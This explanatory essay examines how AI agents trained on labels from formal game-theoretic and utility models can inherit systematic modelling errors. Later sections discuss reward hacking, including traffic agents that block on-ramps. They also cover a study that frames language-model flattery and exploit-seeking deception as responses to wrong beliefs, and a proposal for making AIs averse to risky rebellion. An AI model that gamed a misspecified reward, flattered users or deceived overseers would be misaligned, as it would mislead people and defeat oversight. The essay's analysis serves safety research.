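# Training AI agents on labels computed from formal models that may be wrong

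## How formal models are used to label behaviour, and how they can be wrong

Developers usually teach an AI agent how to behave by training it on human judgements. People write good answers or mark the better of two, and training makes the agent more likely to produce answers like those. For some decisions, economists, game theorists and decision theorists write mathematical models from which a best action can be calculated, and developers can train the agent on that action instead.

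A formal model of a situation sets out the available actions, the possible outcomes, what each party believes and how much each outcome is worth. A model-computed label is a training target that comes from solving such a model, with no person judging the case. Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong carries over into the calculation. Statisticians use the term "misspecification" for a mismatch between a model's assumptions and what the model represents. An agent trained on labels from a misspecified model may learn the mistake as a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way, even in situations unlike those in training.

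In economics, a game is any situation where one party's result depends on what other parties do. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. Those likelihoods are the party's beliefs. A (Nash) equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing only their own. In some games, the only equilibrium has players choosing at random in fixed proportions, which is called a mixed strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, because opponents can beat a predictable player.

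### From a situation to a label

A developer describes a situation, solves it, stores the solution and trains on it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. The situation is a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The formal model adds a utility function, here one with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

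u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar

Under this function, each further dollar is worth less than the one before. To solve the model, a program calculates the guaranteed sum with the same expected utility as the coin flip, which is −100 × ln(0.5e^(−1) + 0.5), or about $38. Since $40 is more than $38, the stored label is "take the sure $40". If utility were simply the number of dollars, the flip would be worth $50 and the label would be the opposite. The program can generate as many items as the developer wants by drawing new prizes and probabilities.

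In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) derived three forms of label from one risk-averse utility function. The simplest is a target action with the reasoning written out, which suits supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to reproduce given answers. They used 1,000 worked answers, and a variant replaced 300 of the questions with ones where two or three options tie exactly for best. They also used 600 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, that ranked the CARA choice above the choice with the highest expected payout. Finally, they trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to rate risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious reasoning.

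Reinforcement learning uses scores of that kind to make high-scoring outputs more probable. A score can also come straight from the formal model, with no network in between. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on small two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In one version, a solver supplied the equilibrium as the target answer. In the other, the language model proposed a strategy for each player and received a score of 1 minus the pair's exploitability, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching if the other's strategy stayed the same, divided by twice the payoff range. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins a point from the other if two coins match and loses a point if they differ. The equilibrium is for both players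 to show heads half the time, which scores 1. If the first player always shows heads and the second shows heads half the time, the second could gain a full point by switching to tails, so the pair scores 0.75.

Labels can also be partly random. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) uses a target utility function to make the gamble with higher utility more likely, but not certain, to become the label. Someone who knew the function exactly would correctly predict between 94% and just under 100% of the labels, depending on the function. These errors are random, unlike the errors from a misspecified model, which follow a pattern.

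### Why developers compute labels

The plainest reason to compute labels from a formal model is cost. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only 400 computed examples for each type of agent. Where a fast solver exists, the supply of labels is almost unlimited. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial poker solver for over 250 million decisions, and they point out that a solver can also label new positions that no human has annotated.

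The poker researchers make a stronger argument, that people are bad teachers of this skill. Strong players mostly exploit weaker ones, people tend to choose a single action where the equilibrium strategy mixes several, and forum posters explain the memorable hands. When the group fine-tuned an open language model on scraped forum text, the model learned poker vocabulary and rules of thumb but did not reliably learn how to play a whole range of possible hands.

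Lu and colleagues care more about explicitness and consistency. They argue that ratings from human annotators may not encode the payoffs and the expectations about other players that determine outcomes in a market or a negotiation. A utility function does encode them, and a developer can inspect and choose it before the agent meets an opponent. The fine-tuned agent should then pursue the same objective across settings without new instructions each time.

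Forethought's essay *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be cautious about gambling for resources, so that even a badly aligned AI would prefer modest pay to a risky rebellion. It argues that people struggle to tell whether an AI followed instructions when it writes millions of lines of code, but that choices between gambles are "easy to reward accurately" because the right choice can be calculated from the desired utility function. That seems correct, but "accurately" here means only that the label agrees with the function, which doesn't help if the function, the beliefs or the description of the situation is wrong.

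### One training item in full

Lu and colleagues print one of their training items, and it is worth going through slowly because nearly everything that can go wrong with a computed label can go wrong with this one. The game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Player A cooperates or defects; player B sees the move and then does one or the other. (The item itself uses neutral words such as LEFT and WEST.)

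| A's move | B's reply | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 81 | 81 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 34 | 90 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 90 | 34 |
| Defect | Defect | 38 | 38 |

The agent is equally likely to be A or B, so the label has to cover its first move as A and its responses to cooperation and defection as B. This version of the agent cares only about its own points. As B, it defects if A cooperates, because that earns it 90 points instead of 81, and it defects if A defects, because that earns it 38 instead of 34.

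As A, the agent moves first, so it needs beliefs about how B will respond. Under the model's assumptions, 28% of second movers return cooperation and 11% cooperate even after a defection. Cooperating is then worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72, so the label for moving first is to cooperate. The label for moving second is to defect, whatever A did. The training example contains this arithmetic as well as the answer.

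The two percentages come from an experiment in which the economists Van Leeuwen and Alger had 112 people play such games. They are the average rates at which the subjects expected each other to cooperate, but Lu and colleagues describe them as the rates at which the subjects did cooperate, which were 31% and 6%. The mistake does not change the label in this case, since the actual rates give 48.57 against 41.12.

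### Six kinds of modelling error

Elsewhere, a wrong belief can change the label. With the 11% held fixed, A's label flips from cooperate to defect once the share of second movers who return cooperation falls below about 20.7%, the point where 34 + 47q equals 43.72. Across the six versions of the game that the human subjects played, that share ranged from 15% to 50% depending on the payoffs, but the training items use 28% throughout. The next table shows the label A would get in each of those six games, first under the fixed beliefs and then under the subjects' observed rates. Payoffs are listed in the order lone defector, both cooperate, both defect, lone cooperator.

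| Payoffs | People who returned cooperation | Cooperate v. defect, fixed beliefs | Cooperate v. defect, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 45 / 15 / 10 | 15% | 19.80 v. 23.25: defect | 15.25 v. 22.50: defect |
| 90 / 55 / 20 / 10 | 20% | 22.60 v. 27.70: defect | 19.00 v. 24.20: defect |
| 80 / 65 / 25 / 20 | 29% | 32.60 v. 31.05: cooperate | 33.05 v. 32.15: cooperate |
| 90 / 65 / 25 / 10 | 31% | 25.40 v. 32.15: defect | 27.05 v. 26.95: cooperate |
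| 80 / 75 / 30 / 20 | 50% | 35.40 v. 35.50: defect | 47.50 v. 32.00: cooperate |
| 90 / 75 / 30 / 10 | 40% | 28.20 v. 36.60: defect | 36.00 v. 30.60: cooperate |

Half the labels change, all from defecting to cooperating. In the 90 / 65 / 25 / 10 game, the observed rates favour cooperating by only a tenth of a point, which could be rounding. In the two games where mutual cooperation yields 75 points, they clearly favour cooperating, by 15.5 and 5.4 points, although in the first of these the fixed beliefs favour defecting by only a tenth of a point. The fixed belief is about right on average but too pessimistic in the games where mutual cooperation yields the most. This label error is systematic because it depends on features of the case, so a learner can learn it as a rule.

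A label that stores only an action also omits how much better that action was than the alternatives. If the belief in the printed item falls from 21% to 20%, the value of cooperating drops by less than half a point, but the label flips. Nie and colleagues prove a version of this for their games. For any fixed pair of strategies, exploitability changes by at most twice the largest change in any payoff, so a small payoff error causes only a small error in the score. A solver that returns a single equilibrium has no such guarantee. As the stakes in matching pennies shrink towards zero, the solution stays at half heads, half tails. At zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver with common tie-breaking rules returns something like "always heads". The theorem concerns the training signal, and Nie and colleagues do not claim that it settles how the trained model behaves.

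A model can also produce a wrong label because it omits variables that affect which action is right. The printed item describes a single meeting, in which B gains 9 points by defecting on a cooperator. Suppose instead that after each round there is some chance δ of another, and that A responds to a defection by defecting in every later round. B can then cooperate and get 81 in every round, for an expected total of 81/(1 − δ), or defect and get 90 once and 38 in each later round, for an expected total of 90 + 38δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better for B once δ exceeds 9/52, about 17%. If the players instead spend one round punishing and then return to cooperating, the threshold is 9/43, about 21%. The label can therefore be wrong for two firms that deal with each other every month, even if every figure in the original item is correct.

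Some omissions are harmless, and a modeller can sometimes choose a model for that reason. The coin-flip example leaves out how much money the agent already has. Under logarithmic utility, another standard choice, that omission would matter, because an agent with less than $80 should take the sure $40 and one with more should flip the coin. Under CARA, the answer is the same at any wealth. Forethought counts this among CARA's main advantages, since whoever sets the reward doesn't have to know what else the agent owns or expects to receive.

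The utility function itself may be wrong. The agent in the printed item is indifferent to B's result, unlike most people. Lu and colleagues fit a richer utility function to the human subjects' choices, in which a player loses 0.24 points for every point by which they come out ahead. A second mover who defects on a cooperator gets 90 points and finishes 56 ahead, so the function subtracts 13.4 and leaves 76.6. Cooperating gives 81, so the label for that decision changes from defect to cooperate.

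The label also flips under the utility function of their second agent, *homo moralis*, which puts half its weight on what would happen if everybody played the same strategy. Cooperating first, returning cooperation and punishing defection scores 65.3 on this measure, against 56.6 for the self-interested label. A weight of about 7% is enough to flip the label, and they estimate a weight of 10% for the human subjects.

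A small error in a single parameter can have the same effect. If α is 0.008 instead of 0.01, the coin flip is worth slightly more than $40 and the label reverses. Wang, Li and Chen propose calibrating the function with a survey of the person or company that will use the agent, which reintroduces human judgement and its errors. Their own experiments used six standard settings, from risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse.

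A modeller can get the payoffs and the utility right and still apply the wrong solution concept, the rule that turns a model into an answer. The printed item's answer is A's best reply to the average behaviour of laboratory subjects. In the same game's equilibrium between two self-interested players, B always defects, so A compares 34 with 38 and defects too. The item's instructions tell the agent to assume that its opponent is also strategic, but the arithmetic assumes that more than a quarter of opponents pass up 9 points they could gain by defecting. These assumptions are inconsistent unless "strategic" is meant very loosely.

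A related error occurs when an equilibrium is mixed and the label records only the most likely action. The label then omits the proportions in which the player should mix actions, which protect the player from exploitation. Wang and colleagues therefore use the full proportions as the target in their poker work. Language models still have trouble matching the proportions even where they no longer make bad moves. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, ten models played against the exact equilibrium in 27 solved games. One played about as well as the equilibrium, but none mixed its actions the way the equilibrium does.

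A formal model provides no labels for situations it doesn't represent, so the agent has to extrapolate to them. In the prisoner's dilemma items, A and B can't talk first, sign a contract or walk away, and no third party is harmed. To make the agent's preferences distinctive, Lu and colleagues also drew 80% of the items from payoffs where its best strategy differs from that of an altruist or of someone who dislikes inequality. Cases where selfish and decent people would do the same thing are therefore rarer in training than among prisoner's dilemmas generally.

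Whether training transfers to new situations can depend on which situations the agent is trained on. *Pedagogical Games* fine-tunes language models on explicitly defined moral rewards, and training on numerical games alone cut harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. This happened only with repeated public goods games, where members of a group pay into a common pot, and not with two-player reciprocity games. Sometimes it isn't feasible to train on the important situation. Zhang and colleagues want their agents to refuse a gamble on seizing power, but they can feasibly train only on low-stakes bets.

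The last source of error is translation. Lu and colleagues generate each item from its payoffs, so the text and the model agree by construction. But an agent in the world meets situations in prose, and someone has to turn that prose into a model before a solver can run. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model does this. One rewrites a description in a formal game language for an outside solver. Another works out what each player knows at each point and then builds the tree of possible moves. Losing a single detail in translation can make the solver's answer wrong. If the translation of the printed item omits the fact that B sees A's move, B can no longer respond to that move in the model, and defecting earns A between 4 and 9 points more than cooperating, whatever B does. The solver then returns "defect", although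 the right answer, given the beliefs stated in the item, was "cooperate".

### Wrong relative to what

A model is wrong only relative to some standard, and the cases above use different standards. In some, the standard is fact, such as whether the players will meet again, or whether half of these opponents return cooperation or 28% do. Errors involving beliefs, omitted variables and translations can mostly be judged this way, and more data can settle disputes about them.

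A second standard is what people do. The printed item's label favours B, which is to defect on a cooperator. Across the six games, 69% of the human subjects agreed with that label, and in one game exactly half did. The same choice can look good or bad depending on whether it is compared with what people do or with a calculation. For this reason, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how 20 language models choose between gambles, compares the models with both human subjects and an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

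A model that meets this standard in one setting may not meet it in another. Collins's *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* explains a well-known puzzle from the economist Matthew Rabin. Many people would turn down a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. If someone would refuse that bet at every level of wealth, a standard utility function fitted to their choices implies that they would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip, however large the prize. Hardly anyone would do that. Collins attributes the problem to the assumption that the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, which a single refusal cannot support. A labeller who calibrated a utility function on small bets and then used it to label large ones would be relying on the same assumption.

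The third standard is what people value on reflection, which behaviour doesn't reveal directly. Someone who keeps the 90 points may well think afterwards that they ought to have returned the favour. This standard is particularly difficult for formal models because a utility function puts every outcome on one scale. Sun and colleagues cite the criticism that preference-based methods oversimplify human values, which change over time and include goods that people can't rank against each other. That criticism also applies to methods that learn from human ratings, so it isn't a reason to prefer raters to solvers.

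A model can fail one of these standards and meet another, and Forethought's proposal deliberately does this. An agent with α = 0.01 refuses any coin flip that could lose it $70, even if the prize is the whole world economy. This is a very poor description of how people behave. Forethought grants that such agents might seem "a little silly", but replies that an AI's attitude to risk need not seem sensible to us, since the aim is an agent that people would be safer living alongside. Whether the function suits that purpose depends on what people want from a powerful machine, which can't be determined by surveying how they themselves gamble.

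## What a learner does with systematic errors

Wrong training labels can do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on which cases they affect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, every type of case still has about nine right labels for each wrong one, and a learner that follows the majority gets every type right. If the wrong labels are instead on exactly the cases where two firms will deal with each other again, the learner sees only wrong labels for those cases and learns a wrong rule about them.

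The arithmetic for random errors is short. Suppose the possible labels are "cooperate" and "defect", and that without errors a share p of the labels for some type of case would be "cooperate". If each label flips with probability σ, the share becomes

(1 − σ)p + σ(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2σ)(p − ½)

As long as σ is below one half, the label's probability after flipping is on the same side of one half as p, so the more common label stays the more common one. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) uses the same factor, 1 − 2σ, to prove that one simple classifier makes the same decisions with or without the flips. But at σ = 0.4, the flips shrink a 60–40 majority to 52–48, and a learner needs about 26 times as many examples to detect it with the same confidence.

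A learner's protection against label errors can weaken or disappear when the errors depend on the case. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) shows that with ten possible labels, evenly spread errors leave the best classifier unchanged until 90% of the labels are wrong. If the error rate depends on the correct label, that limit can be as low as 50%. If the errors cluster near the boundary between two answers, accuracy can drop even when few labels are wrong.

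Modelling errors often produce wrong labels near the boundary where two actions are equal in value. A slightly wrong belief or parameter changes a label only there, as with the prisoner's dilemma item whose label flips when one belief drops from 21% to 20%. Each of these mistakes does little harm, because the second-best action is almost as good as the best. An omitted variable can move the boundary much further and cause mistakes that lose the agent much more.

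### More data and the closest wrong answer

More data reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Suppose a labeller's estimates of some quantity are too high by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n independent estimates has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 1/n, where 0.01 is the squared bias and 1/n is the variance. This error is 0.02 with 100 estimates and 0.0101 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.01.

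The same thing happens when a modeller fits a formal model to data, such as a utility function to people's choices, and no setting of the parameters matches the truth. Berk and Huber worked out general conditions for where the fit ends up in the 1960s, as *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) recounts. Halbert White extended this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). With enough data, the estimates still converge, but they may converge to the wrong value for the quantity the modeller cares about.

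That limit is the pseudo-true value, the θ that minimises the average of log m(x) − log p_θ(x) over real data, where m(x) is the true probability of an observation x and p_θ(x) is its probability under the model with parameters θ. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. When the model is wrong, the fit therefore converges to the model's closest approximation to the truth, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification".

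Which fit is closest depends on which cases are in the data. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the modeller fits a straight line. With data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. With data spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is y = 2x − 2/3. At x = 3, where the truth is 9, the first line gives 2.8 and the second 5.3. Each line fits fairly well over the range of its own data, so a modeller who checked only that range might be satisfied with it.

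A neural network trained on labels computed from one of those lines learns the line, even though it could represent the curve. It will also do very well on any test that uses fresh labels from the same line, because such a test measures how closely the network matches that line.

### What happens when the model leaves something out

Omitting a variable can cause two kinds of error, depending on how the modeller set the remaining weights. Suppose an offer's true value is money + 2 × trust, where "trust" is how much the deal improves relations with the other side and both are measured as differences from their averages.

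One modeller simply assumes that only money matters and gives it a weight of 1. Another estimates the weight on money from records of how past deals turned out, but the records don't include trust. In those deals, each extra unit of money came with 0.6 units less trust, perhaps because hard bargaining annoys people. The average value of a deal that brought a given amount of money was therefore

money + 2 × (−0.6 × money) = −0.2 × money

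The estimated weight on money is −0.2, although the true weight is 1. A million more deals would produce about the same estimate, because the recorded deals with more money did turn out slightly worse.

The two models make opposite mistakes:

| Offers (money, trust) | True values | Weight of 1, assumed | Weight of −0.2, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) v. (1, 0) | 3 v. 1: take the first | 3 v. 1: take the first | −0.6 v. −0.2: take the second (wrong) |
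| (3, −1.8) v. (1, −0.6) | −0.6 v. −0.2: take the second | 3 v. 1: take the first (wrong) | −0.6 v. −0.2: take the second |

The estimated model is right when money and trust move together as they did in the records, but wrong when only money differs. The assumed model is right in that case, but wrong when gaining money reduces trust.

A modeller would probably notice a negative weight on money. A slope of −0.3 would be harder to catch, because it gives a weight of 0.4, which looks reasonable but is less than half the true figure. If trust and money were unrelated in the records, the weight on money would be correct and the only error would be the missing weight on trust.

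A student trained on labels from either model learns to give trust zero weight, because trust doesn't help predict the label once the money is known. This holds even if every prompt describes the state of relations in detail. Such prompts may make things worse, because the student then sees thousands of cases where trust was described and made no difference to the label. If the prompts never mention trust, the student gets no direct evidence about it and may rely instead on what it learned from human text.

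The same bias can arise with perfect labels. If people who know everything about the deals rate them correctly, but the developer's prompts mention only the money, the student will still learn the weight of −0.2. Checking the labels one by one would not reveal the problem.

### Mixing computed labels with real ones

Developers can combine computed labels with some real ones, and the question is then how many computed labels to add. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, answer it for linear models fitted by least squares. They write each real label as the true value plus random noise, and each synthetic label as the true value plus random noise plus a systematic error d. The expected squared error on the cases the model will face is then

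(A⁻¹u)ᵀ Q (A⁻¹u) + tr(Q A⁻¹ N A⁻¹)

Here A measures how much information the training inputs together carry about each weight, and Q describes which cases the model will face. The vector u adds up the systematic errors along each input feature (u = Xᵀd, where X holds the synthetic inputs), and N does the same for the random noise. The left term is the bias and the right term is the variance.

The formula is easier to follow with a single weight. Suppose there are 100 real labels with a noise variance of 1, and all inputs have size 1. Ba and colleagues assume that synthetic labels are at least as noisy as real ones, but a solver normally adds no random noise, so the m computed labels here have none. If the formal model's weight is off by δ, the expected squared error is (m²δ² + 100)/(100 + m)².

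| Computed labels added | No systematic error | Weight off by 0.1 | Weight off by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 25 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0331 |
| 10,000 | under 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0392 |

If a weight in the formal model is off by 0.1, adding a hundred computed labels halves the student's error, but adding ten thousand removes almost all of that gain. If the weight is off by 0.2, adding ten thousand makes the error about four times as large as it would be with only the real labels. The best number to add is the noise variance divided by δ², where δ is the error in the weight. That number is 100 when δ is 0.1 and 25 when δ is 0.2, however many real labels there are. Adding more than this increases the error, which weakens the main attraction of computed labels, their almost unlimited supply.

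Ba and colleagues tested the prediction on a standard set of photographs, with the same images labeled by models of varying accuracy. As the labels got worse, fewer model-labeled images were worth adding, and an estimate from a small set of trusted labels came close to the best number. A rule based only on the images always added all of them.

Estimates of this kind need real labels on examples that vary in the features the formal model might get wrong. Suppose trust is at its average in every real example and varies only in the computed ones. Then the data would look the same whether trust matters and the computed labels wrongly ignore it, or trust doesn't matter and the computed labels are right. Ba and colleagues prove this for linear models. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) has a similar result for classifiers, in which two different truths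 produce identical noisy labels, so no learner can be right about both. Agents that train on small bets and may later face a gamble on seizing power lack trusted labels for that gamble, where a mistake would matter most.

### When a student outdoes its teacher

So far the student has had no knowledge of its own, but a language model is trained on a large amount of text before anyone fine-tunes it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller, less capable ones and found that the student could outperform its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a strong model can correct its supervisor's errors and do well on cases where the supervisor is uncertain or wrong.

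*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. Its explanation is that the two have learned different things, and the student picks up what the teacher has learned while keeping some of what it had already learned. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a version of this for a simplified neural network. The teacher has learned an easy, specialised skill, and the student has a harder, more general one from pre-training. The student acquires the easy skill from the teacher's imperfect labels and keeps the hard one, but too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard one.

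The amount of training also matters in practice. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models on the outputs of other models, using 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (pieces of text). Students beat weaker teachers only when the data were limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. A student large enough to represent everything its teacher does will eventually reproduce all of it, including the mistakes.

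None of these works used a formal model as the teacher, and there is reason to expect that prior knowledge would help less with one. A student is less likely to copy errors that are hard to learn, such as the idiosyncratic slips of a small neural network. A formal model's errors tend to be simple because the model itself is simple. "Ignore trust" is a very easy rule for a network to learn, and a solver can supply enough examples to teach it. But a light fine-tune, such as the 400 examples that Lu and colleagues used for each type of agent, might leave intact much of what the student had already learned about trust.

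### Copying a mistake and searching for one

Supervised fine-tuning copies errors roughly as often as they occur. If a solver is wrong in 5% of cases, a model that imitates it accurately will be wrong in about 5% of similar ones. Reinforcement learning on a wrong scoring formula can do much worse, because the agent tries out actions and moves towards those that score highest, including any that the formula overrates.

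*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a wrong reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is some irrelevant feature that happens to earn reward. Suppose α is one half and s is 1 for answers in a confident style and 0 for the rest. An agent's existing answers are of three types:

| Answer | How often the agent gives it | Truly acceptable | Reward |
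|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 45% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Poor | 45% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Poor but confident | 10% | 20% | 0.60 |

Across these answers, the reward correlates strongly with acceptability (0.74). Yet an agent that maximises the reward gives only poor but confident answers, which are acceptable 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a student that imitates the existing behaviour.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some ordinary "base" policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. They also prove a limit on the damage. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r for the correlation,

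true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. In the example, always giving the sound answer has a χ² of about 1.2, and the right-hand side is just above zero, so the true reward can't fall. Always giving the confident answer has a χ² of 9 because that answer was rare, and the right-hand side is negative. The correlation says little about actions that the base policy seldom took.

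They tested this in five settings. In one, they trained a language model against a reward model learned from preferences, and the language model's true reward, as scored by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The other four were simulators with hand-written rewards, and the table gives the median true reward over five runs for each (higher is better).

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
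|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards a spot from which all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The reward in the pandemic row clearly omits a variable, and training on it did far more harm than leaving the base policy unchanged. In the traffic task, the agent learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

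Three of these tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether more capable agents do more damage. They wrote nine wrong rewards and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five cases the true reward fell as the agents got larger, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In a traffic task, for example, small agents merged smoothly, while large ones stopped the merging cars altogether. When the wrong reward contained all the right terms but weighted them incorrectly, larger agents did worse in only one case out of four. When it replaced or left out a term, or measured only part of the road, they did worse in four out of five. Nine cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that omissions are more dangerous than wrong weights.

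Imitation differs less from reinforcement learning when the label is the solution to a formal model. The solver has already searched for the highest-scoring action, so a student that copies the solver also copies any overrated action it found. But the solver can search only the actions that the modeller listed, while an agent in reinforcement learning may find one that nobody thought of, such as parking on a ramp.

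A wrong model can still be useful for training. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains web and computer agents inside a language model that imitates the environment and decides whether the agent succeeded. They argue that the imitation needn't be perfectly realistic if it is varied and informative and gets cause and effect right. Agents trained first in the imitation and then in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real one, with less than a tenth of the real data. This fits the arithmetic for mixed labels, where some flawed data help and real data correct part of the error. The result is less reassuring about values, because the real environment shows an agent whether its purchase went through but not whether it should have given weight to trust.

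### Agents that hold the wrong model themselves

So far the wrong model has been the teacher's, but economists have also studied agents who believe a wrong model themselves and keep learning from experience. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) define a steady state in which each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest to the truth among those it considers possible. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, given the data that the agent's own strategy produces. A Nash equilibrium is the same except that the beliefs must be correct. They prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

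One of their examples is an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises, and sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent and feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't know that an unusually bad performance tends to precede a better one, and believes that any change is due to the feedback. If she starts by criticising everyone below average, those students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and uses more of it. If she is penalised for unfair criticism, losing two points for every point by which the student was above average, she ends up criticising about 81% of students, and her new data support her theory as well as the old data did.

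A wrong model doesn't always lead to wrong behaviour, however. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who believes the rate on each extra dollar is constant. If she estimates that rate from how her tax bill varies around her usual income, she gets the rate on her next dollar right. Her decision depends on that figure, so she works exactly the right amount. If she instead assumes that her average rate applies to the next dollar, she underestimates the rate and works too much.

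Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the theory to language models and argue that flattery, fabrication and deception are rational responses to a wrong model of the world. Their flattery model has two actions, agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting the user, which win approval with probabilities p_S and p_H. The agent believes that these two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that makes agreement look better makes honesty look worse. Its estimate of the approval for agreeing settles at

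θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

where π is how often it agrees. It goes on agreeing if θ is above one half. Suppose honesty wins approval 90% of the time and agreement 60%. An agent that always agrees finds θ = 0.6 and carries on, although it would do better to be honest. One that always corrects finds θ = 0.1 and stays honest. If both probabilities are below one half, whichever action the agent takes looks worse than the other, and it switches back and forth. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. An agent without the false belief needs only p_H > p_S.

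The mathematics is sound given the belief, but the experiments are weak evidence that language models hold it. Xu and colleagues put six language models through 50 rounds of the game without retraining them, showing each its ten most recent actions and rewards. As predicted, the models were honest where only honesty was rewarded, varied in their outcomes where both actions were rewarded, and switched often where neither was. But an agent with no beliefs, which repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure, would also switch most where rewards are rare and stick with either action where they are common. An agent with a correct model but only ten observations could also get stuck on one action if it seldom tried the other. Xu and colleagues say the results rule out standard equilibrium models, but those models describe agents that already know the rewards, which these agents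 did not.

A larger problem with their deception experiment is that the agents were given their beliefs about the risk of being caught in the system prompt. An agent could report honestly for 10 points or attempt an exploit that earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if caught, so the exploit had the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught was below 45%. Some agents attempted it nearly every time, even as capture became almost certain, but they had been told that the risk was below 10% and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". Agents told that the risk was above 90% almost never tried, even when there was no risk. These results show that the models followed instructions about what to believe, but not that training gives models such beliefs or that the beliefs would persist without the instruction.

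In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent believes the wrong model, and its own actions produce the evidence that sustains the belief. In supervised fine-tuning on a wrong model's labels, the labels are fixed before the student does anything, and the student needn't believe what the solver assumed. It might know that half of its opponents return cooperation and defect anyway, because it learned that "defect" is the answer in exercises of this type. In that case, correcting its beliefs would not change its behavior, but new labels might.

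Lu and colleagues' training items state the assumed rates of cooperation along with the answer, so a student could learn the belief as well as the action. If it learns that too few people return cooperation, and therefore defects whenever it moves first, it never finds out who would have returned cooperation, so nothing in its later experience contradicts the belief.

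## Language models trained on optimal play in economic games

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on their solved prisoner's dilemmas to produce two agents. One is purely self-interested, and the other is the "Kantian" *homo moralis*, which gives half its weight to what would happen if everyone played its strategy. Every training item used the same assumptions about other players, including that 33% of people cooperate when they move first.

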